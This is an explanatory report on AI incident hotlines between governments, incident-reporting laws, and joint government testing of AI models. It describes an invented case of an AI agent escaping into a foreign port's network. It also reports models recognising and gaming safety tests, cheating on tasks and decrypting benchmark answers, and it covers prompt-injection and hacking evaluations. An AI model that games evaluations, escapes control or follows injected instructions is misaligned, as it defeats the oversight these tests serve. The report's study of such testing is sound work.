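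Practice seems to matter at least as much as the wording of an agreement. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange the notices required by arms-control treaties. The American center is staffed around the clock, and the two centers test their line every two hours (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*). The centers exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START treaty alone. On 11 September 2001, when the Pentagon's line to the Russian military was down, the State Department used the centers' line to tell Moscow that an American military alert was not aimed at Russia.

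Norway had no such line to Russia in 1995. Its scientists told the Russian Foreign Ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Defence Ministry. Russian radar detected the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin put the country's nuclear forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the Russian risk reduction center would have delivered the notice. They may be right, though nobody outside Russia knows why the notice wasn't passed on. An AI warning could likewise reach a foreign ministry but not the engineers who need to disconnect a server.

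### Calls that China did not take

In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon that had entered its airspace. The defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had agreed to set up in 2008. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recounts that the Chinese military did not connect the call. The Chinese Defense Ministry later said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

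Chinese officials had been slow to respond in earlier crises. President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Bill Clinton's call for several days after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. When a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided in 2001, the Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. Elmgren and Koh note that a call on the Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice, so the link is slow even when both sides want to use it.

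Freeman and McFarland give several explanations for why China might not answer a hotline during a crisis. Chinese leaders regard hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders", which encourage the United States to operate near China's coast because it expects to be able to resolve a collision by talking. Chinese strategists also see crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage. Officials below the top leadership risk accusations of foreign influence if they deal directly with another government, so nobody answers until the leaders have settled on a response.

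One call did succeed, in the autumn of 2020, when General Mark Milley used the link to reassure the Chinese military, which feared that the United States might attack before its presidential election. China wanted the information then, whereas in the balloon dispute it was the aggrieved party and had little to learn from Austin. By this reasoning, China would probably accept an American warning about an agent loose in a Chinese port, but it is much less certain that it would answer an American call complaining about a Chinese agent loose in an American port.

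Better design could remove some of the obstacles. Freeman and McFarland favour Ruhl's idea of a text line on which an official can acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior officer could then confirm receipt at once and leave the answer to the leadership. Elmgren and Koh would keep the line in regular use for minor matters, so that a message alone would not signal a crisis. The civilian hosts they prefer would protect the line less than they might seem to, because China also suspended climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Officials would be wise to also send a warning by a second route, perhaps directly from one technical agency to the other.

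### False alarms, late admissions and revealing warnings

A false alarm can come from faulty detection or from a correct observation that someone misreads. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and Colonel Stanislav Petrov chose not to escalate the alert. With AI, the more likely mistake is about who or what is responsible. Investigators may blame an AI agent for a human hacker's work, or the reverse. If a government sends too many mistaken warnings, the other side will stop reacting to them. Each warning could therefore state the sender's confidence, and a standard format for withdrawing warnings would make corrections less embarrassing.

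Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but make late warnings more common. The 1971 agreement partly addressed this problem by covering unexplained incidents, so a government could report one before it knew the cause. An AI channel could likewise let a government ask the other side whether a strange program is theirs without accusing them of anything.

Fear of lawsuits can delay an admission, and so can the hope of fixing the problem before anyone notices. Australia did not hear of the OpenAI agent's June intrusion until September. Two governments sharing warnings voluntarily cannot punish such a delay, but they could agree that a warning is not an admission of legal responsibility. They could also record when the sender first knew of the incident, so that a later review would show how long it waited. If a government often waited until its rival had discovered the problem, the rival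 would be unlikely to believe its claims of an accident.

Warnings are hardest to send when they reveal a secret. Suppose the agent in the invented case entered the port's network through a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The port needs to know about the flaw to keep other intruders out, but an intelligence service could use the same description to break into American networks. The United States could first ask the software's maker to fix the flaw and meanwhile tell China only which servers to disconnect. That would protect the port but leave every other user of the software exposed for a few days.

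A warning can also reveal how the sender found out. If an American spy agency had noticed the agent inside the port before the company did, a prompt message would reveal to Beijing that the agency was watching the port's network. American officials might therefore delay the warning until the company found the intrusion itself. The receiver has a similar problem, because confirming that the agent got in means admitting a weakness in the port's defences. An acknowledgement should therefore mean only that the message arrived.

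### Reports from companies to their own governments

A government cannot warn another about an incident it has not heard of. Laws that require companies to report incidents could supply this information, but their deadlines and definitions vary widely.

| Place | Main deadline | What companies must report |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models |
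| New York (RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | "Critical safety incidents" at large frontier developers |
| European Union (AI Act and its code of practice) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | "Serious incidents" involving the most capable general-purpose models |
| China (cybersecurity incident rules, from November 2025) | 1 hour for operators of critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Larger cybersecurity incidents, whether or not AI is involved |

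California's law, SB 53, would probably not cover the invented case. It counts loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agent that reached the port hurt nobody and simply used an open connection. The final version of New York's law draws heavily on California's, so its shorter deadline would not help much with an escape that falls outside the definition.

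The European rules are better suited to a warning channel. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the act, allows two days for a first report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights to an outside computer.

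China's cybersecurity rules require the fastest reporting, but from network owners, who may not know that an AI agent is responsible. The port operator would have an hour to report a serious break-in after discovering it, and would probably describe it as an ordinary hack. Beijing could then spend two weeks looking for a foreign intelligence service before California's law, if it applied at all, required the American company to report. China has at least begun to plan for AI emergencies as a separate category. Its 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to Elmgren and Koh.

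American reports also go to the wrong place for warning another government. California's go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to the federal government but does not have to. A federal rule could require developers to call CAISI within hours whenever a model may have reached computers abroad, and to send a full report later. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but would start building the channel anyway, because negotiations take time and AI is advancing quickly.

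The two governments would still need a common definition, since they can use similar words for different aims. Kimmel warns that when President Xi Jinping calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. Negotiators could test a definition on invented cases before signing it. If American and Chinese officials separately read the story of the port and disagreed about whether it called for a warning, they would know which words to change.

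## How two governments test the same AI model

In a joint test, governments look for dangers before something goes wrong, whereas they use an incident channel afterward. Small choices in testing can greatly change the results, so two competent teams may report very different scores for the same model.

### From question to publication

In an invented example, Canada and Japan, which both have AI institutes in the Network, want to know whether a new open-weight model could help criminals break into hospital computers. They first agree on a more precise question than "Is the model dangerous?", because a model may be able to hack a hospital and still refuse to do it. If Canada left the model's safeguards in place and Japan removed them, Canada would measure how the model responds to an ordinary user, while Japan would measure what it can do for a determined criminal. The two countries decide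 to test what the model can do without safeguards, because criminals can remove them from a model they have downloaded.

The two governments then choose exactly which version of the model to test. Developers release several versions under similar names, and other people publish compressed copies that run on cheaper computers and may perform worse. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) concluded from a pilot exercise that the version, the compression and the hardware may all affect a score. Canada and Japan can download the same copy of a model whose files are public and check that the files are identical. With a closed model, they would need the developer to promise not to update it during the test.

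Access is simple in this case because each institute can run the model on its own computers. Testers of a closed model usually send their questions to the developer's computers through an application programming interface (API), the connection that paying customers use. If the developer switched off its filters for only one institute, the two institutes' scores would differ partly because of the filters.

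The partners choose one set of 40 hacking tasks for the test. If each country used its own set, a lower score in Canada might only mean that the Canadian tasks were harder. Someone must also check that the model can solve every task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a task whose instructions gave the wrong file name, which ruined four of one model's ten attempts.

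Elicitation probably causes the most trouble. In the 2024 pilot, American testers put more work into their prompts and got a score almost ten points higher than British testers did with the same model on the same reading test. Partners therefore have to agree on the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the temperature (which controls how random the model's word choice is) and the amount of text the model may use before it must stop. Identical settings are best for checking each other's work. To find the most that the model can do, each team should try its own methods and both should report the higher score.

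Each institute then runs the test and keeps complete logs. Scoring a hacking task is usually easy, because the model either finds a hidden piece of text or does not. Behaviour is harder to score. In one of the Network's exercises, some agents began a harmful job and then paused to ask the user a question. Human reviewers failed them for partly complying, while some AI judges passed them. Two countries could therefore score the same agent differently if one used human reviewers and the other used an AI judge.

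Canada and Japan should each record their own scores before comparing results, so that neither is tempted to adjust a surprising figure. They can then read the logs for the tasks where their scores differ. In the pilot, the score Singapore measured on a mathematics test rose from about 90 to 96 percent after the teams shared their code and corrected differences in how they had limited and read the model's answers. Singapore might not have noticed the problem if it had tested alone.

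The partners should decide what to publish before anyone knows the result, because a government that dislikes a score has a reason to block its publication. Canada might want to warn hospitals about the model, while Japan might fear that a warning would advertise a free hacking tool to criminals. Seah and colleagues avoided such a dispute by calling the models they tested "Model A", "Model B" and so on. That works for a study of methods, but a hospital would not learn which model to guard against.

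### How one model can score 30 or 97 percent

Canada gives the model one attempt at each task, and it solves 12 of the 40, or 30 percent. A different set of 40 tasks would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures this uncertainty:

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.07, or about 7 percentage points

Two standard errors on either side give a range of roughly 16 to 44 percent. If another model scored 40 percent, Canada could not be confident that the other model was better at hacking. Halving the standard error would take four times as many tasks.

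Japan allows ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them succeeds. Suppose that the model had a 30 percent chance on every task and that its attempts were independent, meaning that the result of one had no bearing on the next. It would fail all ten attempts at a task with a probability of 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3 percent. Japan would then expect a score of:

1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.97, or about 97 percent

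Real tasks vary in difficulty, and that variation matters. All three sets of tasks in this table have the same score with one attempt.

| The model's chances on the 40 tasks | Expected score, one attempt | Expected score, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% on every task | 30% | 97% |
| Certain to solve 12, unable to solve 28 | 30% | 30% |
| 90% on 8 tasks, 40% on 12, unable to solve 20 | 30% | 50% |

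The last row is the most realistic. Seah and colleagues gave two models ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks. One model had both successes and failures on 49 percent of the tasks, and the other on 57 percent. On the remaining tasks, each model either succeeded all ten times or failed all ten times.

Repeated attempts at a task are not fully independent. At a low temperature, a model may try nearly the same plan every time. A fault in the test computer can spoil every attempt. But if the testers tell the model that its answer was wrong and let it continue, its later attempts should be better than its first.

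Extra attempts at each task also do little to reduce the standard error. For the tasks in the last row, averaging ten attempts would lower it only from about 7 points to 6, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Seah and colleagues similarly found no significant improvement when going from five attempts to ten.

Canada's 30 percent and Japan's 50 percent could therefore both be correct. One attempt is the better guide if a hospital would notice a failed break-in and shut the intruder out. Ten may be too few if the criminal has stolen an encrypted file and can work on it at home. The written plan for the test, or protocol, must specify:

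- the number of attempts, and whether one success is enough
- the limits on time and text for each attempt
- whether the model learns that an answer was wrong
- which faulty tasks the partners will exclude
- how they will report uncertainty

### Four forms of cooperation

Canada and Japan did not need anyone's permission to test an open-weight model. Other forms of cooperation require governments to reveal more, or less.

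| Form | What each side reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of methods only | How it designs and runs tests | Produces no shared finding about any model |
| Parallel tests of an open-weight model | Its settings, scores and logs, and any private tasks it contributes | Usually comes after the model's release |
| Division of domains | Its findings, and enough of its method to be believed | Partners may not check each other's work |
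| Shared access to an unreleased model | The host reveals a future product and its flaws, and the visitor may reveal its tasks | Needs the company's consent and often its government's |

Governments can exchange testing methods without agreeing to test anything together. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the Network completed its first guide to best practice in July 2026. In October Britain and Canada agreed to share evaluation practices and information about frontier risks, but they promised only to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

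Parallel tests of an open-weight model are probably the best form of joint testing for rival governments. An American and a Chinese institute could each test the same model at home, and neither would have to trust the other's account. But if their scores differed, they would have to compare sensitive elicitation techniques to find out why.

Partners can test more by dividing the work. In the Network's 2025 tests of AI agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, while Britain led the work on hacking. Partners can also divide a test by language. The Network's report on an earlier exercise, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), has separate sections on nine languages.

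However, the partners may not have equal control. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined what each institute did in the Network's three published exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks and Canada translated and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi, but there is no record that either ran a model. The documents do not show whether they wanted to. A government that does not run the model has to trust the scores, which an ally might accept but a rival probably would not. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the test.

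Shared access to a model is most useful before release, when the developer can still fix what the testers find, but this early access is also the easiest to lose. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House wanted American officials to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before UK AISI tested them in September 2026. The administration had reversed its position by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Technical safeguards can limit what each side exposes during such a test, but the test still requires permission.

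### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, two competing companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API. Both companies relaxed some of their models' safeguards so that the tests could run.

In tests of how often models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, meaning no strong tendency to act against their developer's intentions. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

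OpenAI warned that its results did not allow exact comparisons. In one test, it replayed conversations that human testers had designed to mislead OpenAI's models. Claude did well, but other conversations might have exposed Claude's own weaknesses. In another test, errors by the automatic grader made Claude look easier to jailbreak than it was.

Felstead argues that cross-testing helps uncover blind spots specific to one laboratory. Governments that cannot agree on a common test could also use cross-testing, since each side keeps its own methods. However, testing through an API sends the questions to the developer's computers. A company may accept that risk for its ordinary safety tests, but a government could not send classified questions to a rival this way.

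### Common software and standards

Testing software such as UK AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot handles the routine parts of an evaluation. It sends each task to the model, lets the model use tools on an isolated computer, applies the scoring rule and records what happened. Institutes that use the same program can exchange complete tests and read each other's logs easily.

Two institutes that use the same software can still get different results, because each team chooses its own prompts and limits. If the shared scoring code is faulty, both will get the same wrong score and may take their agreement as proof that it is right. For an important test, it would be worth having one partner use different software.

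Shared standards would spare governments from renegotiating every detail for each new model. After its exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI also concluded that more standardisation would make such tests easier to run. But requiring the same prompts for every model could be unfair. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that questions chosen to bring out one model's ability to recognise tests could work hardly better than chance on another.

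A better standard might specify how testers choose the settings, for example by giving them the same number of hours and the same practice tasks for each model. Seah and colleagues similarly recommend a short trial on a few tasks to find suitable settings before the full test. Partners also need to see each other's rules. The American testing framework is unpublished, so other countries could match it only if American officials showed it to them privately.

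### Models that have already seen the test

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) checked four Chinese base models, which have not yet had their final training, for contamination. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same tests, with the correct answers. It reproduced 96 percent of one well-known coding test this way.

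When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, the Baidu model's average over 20 tests fell from 85 to 69 percent, moving the model from first place to last among the four. This correction is strict, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. But two of the other models lost less than two percentage points, so a model can score well without relying on leaks.

The study also found signs that one finished model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had information about the hidden rules of a test. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its list included the four vocal ranges that the grading program would check, although the task had not mentioned them. Music textbooks give these ranges, so this example could be a coincidence. Yet the model wrote out apparent hidden rules while working on 14 percent of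 the tasks, compared with 2 percent for its predecessor.

A model can also find the answers during the test. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* reported that the model had recognised a public test of web searching and decrypted the answers.

New tasks are the best remedy. Canada and Japan could write theirs after downloading the model, so that it could not have trained on them, and run the test without an internet connection. Changing old tasks takes less work and is also informative. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 84 percent of a set of coding tasks but only 68 percent after researchers slightly altered them.

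### Models that behave differently when tested

Many models can tell a test from ordinary use. Li and colleagues showed 12 models records of both and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three American companies did better than its predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months. Neither country can assume that only its rival's models have this problem.

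Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were feigning good behaviour when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. A false description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

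A small experiment a week later seemed to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, but the same line made little difference to Fable 5.1. These figures come from a single task, and the author calls the result very tentative. The result may also fit OpenAI's finding, since the line hinted at what the test was for.

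In a joint test, two governments could get different results because their wording led the model to guess different purposes. They should agree on the wording and check how easily models recognise the test. Li and colleagues' method works with any test compatible with Inspect. The governments also need a rule for when to give no verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

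Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of its behaviour audits, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A foreign government could not tell from this figure how far to discount the audits.

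### Results that go out of date

OpenAI had already released a newer model, GPT-5, by the time it published its half of the 2025 cross-tests. Findings about AI models in general can go out of date even faster. peralice described an ability that models lacked, and four days later tested Fable 5.2, which appeared to have it.

Governments that negotiate each test from the beginning will often finish too late. They could instead agree on a protocol once, rehearse it on an older model and be ready to use it within days of a release. They should record the date, model version and settings with each result.

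Some test results stay useful longer than others. If Canada and Japan show that an open-weight model can break into a hospital's network, hospitals with the same weaknesses will need to defend against that model for as long as criminals have copies. If the model fails to break in, that result may not be reassuring for long, because someone may later find a better prompt or give the model better tools.

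## What joint tests by allied governments have found

Allied governments have published the results of at least six joint tests since 2024. They have learned a good deal about how to test AI models, but the tests have had little visible effect on what companies release.

| Published | Who ran or led the test | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States and Britain | Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release |
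| November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore, for the Network | Llama 3.1 405B, on mathematics, reading and questions in 14 languages |
| December 2024 | United States and Britain | OpenAI's o1, before its release |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and Britain, for the Network | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore and Britain, for the Network | How AI agents handle fraud, private information and hacking tasks |
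| July 2026 | United States and Britain | The hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model |

### The agreement of April 2024

The United States and Britain announced their AI institutes in November 2023 and signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and procedures
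- run at least one joint test on a model already open to the public
- work together on technical safety research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information about all their activities, as far as national laws and contracts allowed

None of this was legally binding, and some of it was weak even as a statement of intent. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* promised that the institutes would "work seamlessly" together. The official summary does not promise shared access to models, and the institutes agreed only to explore transfers of expert staff, although UK AISI described the agreement as a way to provide both.

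The condition about contracts matters because the institutes depend on companies for access to unreleased models. If a company gave British testers a model in confidence, its contract could presumably stop them from sharing their findings with their American partners.

The institutes had planned one joint test of a public model, but by the end of the year they had tested two models before release. The memorandum also committed them to seek similar partnerships with other countries. In the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), the British technology secretary presented the agreement as a basis for wider cooperation and international testing standards. The Network began seven months later.

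### Two models tested before release

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI, which later became CAISI) and UK AISI tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and also tried to get past its safeguards. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their findings four weeks later in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

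The US and UK AI Safety Institutes called their work "separate but complementary tests", meaning that each ran its own tests on the same model. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) described the testing as parallel and noted that only the American results were available for biology. Separate tests examine more of what a model can do, and one team may find a danger that the other misses, but neither can confirm the other's score unless both run the same test.

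The tests of o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, followed the same pattern. US AISI and UK AISI tested it on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and shared the findings with OpenAI before the release. They compared o1 with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and with the older and newer versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Comparing a new model with ones people already use shows how much danger it might add, which is hard to tell from its score on a hacking test alone. The institutes cautioned that the comparisons were meant only to show how far o1's abilities had advanced.

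The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drew stronger conclusions from the Claude results in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, arguing that the findings on biology and safeguards raised alarming questions about the state of AI safety. The safeguard results depended partly on an automated judge, a language model developed for the American tests (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The Network's later exercises showed how often such judges can disagree with people.

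### The same model, three institutes

The Network published its pilot exercise on 20 November 2024, the day after the Claude results. This time the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. Their experts met weekly in October and November to compare their work.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes deliberately chose easy tests. One consisted of mathematics problems for schoolchildren, and another asked questions about short texts, some of which had no answer in the text. Leading models already did so well on both that the scores were of little use for judging how good a model was. This did not matter because the network wanted to study the process of testing together.

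| Institute | Method on the reading test | Reading score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Basic instructions, no worked examples | 73.3 | 94.8% |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four worked examples | 77.5 | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% |
| United States | Detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning, no worked examples | 82.7 | 96.4% |

The scores differed for a different reason on each test. In mathematics, the institutes had meant to use nearly the same method, and the gap almost vanished once they corrected small differences in how they handled the model's answers. On the reading test, they had deliberately chosen different methods. All three scores accurately described what the model did under different conditions, and the institutes suggested reporting the range instead of choosing one.

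An official who sees two conflicting scores needs to know why they differ. More work will resolve a difference caused by a mistake, but if the cause is a choice of method, officials have to decide whether they care more about the model's best performance or its ordinary performance. The participants also proposed registering their plans before a test and agreeing on how to report negative results, which would make it harder to present a later choice as the original plan.

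The American institute also tested the model in 14 languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages with less written material online, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers had shown it examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, so some of the gap may have come from the test. Native speakers could have written better examples. The Network made languages the subject of its next exercise.

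### Safeguards in other languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the February 2025 exercise, joined by Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. According to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), they wanted to know whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages.

The models often passed when tested in conversation. Seah and colleagues, reporting on the next exercise, put the highest pass rates in February at about 99 percent. The models did worst on prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads.

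The February exercise also exposed problems in how the partners scored answers. They used only one AI judge, so they could not tell whether another would have given the same verdicts. Participants worried that seeing the judge's verdicts could influence the human reviewers. In the next exercise, they used two judges and kept the verdicts separate from the reviewers' scoring sheets, though reviewers could still look at the verdicts.

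### Agents, tools and translation

The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest the Network had run. The same nine governments and institutions took part. The published participant lists for the second and third exercises do not include the United States, which had helped lead the pilot.

In the part led by Singapore, the partners tested two agents on fraud and leaks of private information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an honest user asked the agent to read a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was risky only if the agent was careless, such as a request to post messages from a file when one of them contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real harm.

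| Model | Role | Average result | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, larger and closed | Agent | Passed 46% of tasks | 33% to 57% |
| Model B, smaller and open-weight | Agent | Passed 23% of tasks | 14% to 35% |
| Model C, large and closed | Judge | Disagreed with people on 23% of tasks | 15% to 36% |
| Model D, smaller and open-weight | Judge | Disagreed with people on 28% of tasks | 23% to 41% |

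These pass rates are far below those of February. Seah and colleagues think they may show that agents are harder to keep safe than chatbots, though they acknowledge that the two exercises used different models and tasks. The scoring rules also make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent failed if it refused a harmless request or, on some tasks, if it could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks. Model B's average pass rate of 23 percent therefore does not mean that it acted harmfully in the other 77 percent.

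Translation caused further errors. The partners translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools from English, and sometimes translated a name in the task but not in the tool. An agent told in Hindi to email someone may not find that person's Hindi name in an address book still in English. Any model would have the same trouble, but the failure looks like a weakness of the tested model in Hindi. The partners reviewed the translations by hand but could not test every tool.

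Agents passed about 40 percent of the tasks in English, slightly above the combined rate for the other languages. Model A showed this advantage but Model B did not, and no language was consistently safer or more dangerous across the risks. Each language had 156 tasks, run only once, so a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks. The exercise therefore did not establish that safeguards generally work better in English.

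The AI judges were usually too lenient. When a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, the judges classified the request as harmless. In another case, a judge noted that the agent had started on a harmful task but still recorded the result as an outright refusal. The judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Model D's developer claims support only for English. A country that relied on such a judge might overestimate a model's safety in Telugu.

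Access to speakers of more languages is probably the best argument for joint testing. Most institutes do not have enough Telugu or Kiswahili speakers to notice when an automated score is wrong, but a network can find them. Human reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other too, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

Some partners varied the test to see whether the results would hold. South Korea ran Model A five times at each of 11 temperature settings and found no significant difference in how safely it behaved. France noticed that the judge's instructions included identifying the type of task, which the testers already knew. It wrote simpler instructions and tried them on another model.

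### What the hacking tests found about settings

The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) presents them as an effort to improve testing methods as much as to measure models. The three teams first tested two open models with the same settings, then changed one setting at a time.

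Raising the temperature had little effect on one model but made the other less accurate. Faults in the test computers affected 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the models failed. The models could have solved those tasks in other ways, so the faults do not explain every failure, but Seah and colleagues warn that the measured success rates may be too low.

The teams also doubled the amount of text a model could read and write on each attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), but the models solved almost no additional tasks. Seah and colleagues cautioned that stronger models might make better use of a higher limit, and in 2026 UK AISI found that raising such limits changed how capable newer agents appeared. It now advises testers to set high limits for hacking tests. A government that had made the July 2025 finding a fixed rule would have underestimated the next year's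 models.

### A new name and a first guide

The Network took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, replacing the word "safety" with "measurement, evaluation and science". CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes this as a change of mandate towards rigorous and comparable measurement of AI. Britain became the Network's coordinator.

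The United States remained a member after CAISI replaced US AISI, and it hosted the San Diego meeting. CAISI (2026) said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network and for high scientific standards in testing. It has had considerable influence on those standards, because the Network based its first guide largely on a draft by NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight general principles that the members had agreed on by February 2026. For example, evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, state how uncertain the result is, and give enough detail for others to repeat the test. The members had not agreed on which details to keep secret. Canada's institute later proposed publishing as much as possible except sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons and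 methods for breaking safeguards.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its guide, *Best Practice* (2026), which addresses several questions that came up in the exercises. It advises evaluators always to score different models by the same rules, but to vary the prompts when they want to find each model's best performance. The pilot's reading test had shown how much the choice of prompts can change a score. The guide also advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a sample of answers, and to record every change they make to a test and its effect on the result.

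But the guide covers only automated tests that already exist, mainly tests of ability. It leaves out:

- tests of agents
- attempts to break safeguards
- tests of how a model tends to behave
- studies of how much a model helps a person to do something dangerous
- how to interpret the results

The guide leaves out most of what worries governments about frontier models. If Canada and Japan tested a model's ability to hack hospitals, they could use its advice on prompts and scoring but would need other guidance on setting up an agent and its isolated computers. The limits are understandable, since the Network's members wrote for outside evaluators who are new to the work, and they plan to cover agents next. Still, their work is progressing more slowly than the models. The Network finished the guide, which excludes agents, a year after running its exercise on them.

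The Network does not appear to have published a fourth joint exercise. Since July 2025 its members have mostly produced guidance and held workshops.

### A joint test of a Chinese model

The American and British institutes resumed publishing joint results in July 2026, this time about a model from a country outside the Network. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

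One test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, the most capable American models reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight hacking model of the previous month, reached step 11. Another test gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked them to turn each flaw into a working attack. The best models were able to run any code on the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

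Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models had done so six and seven times. Kimi K3 can therefore carry out the attack, but its success rate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from less than 1 percent to about 45 percent. A real company would be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

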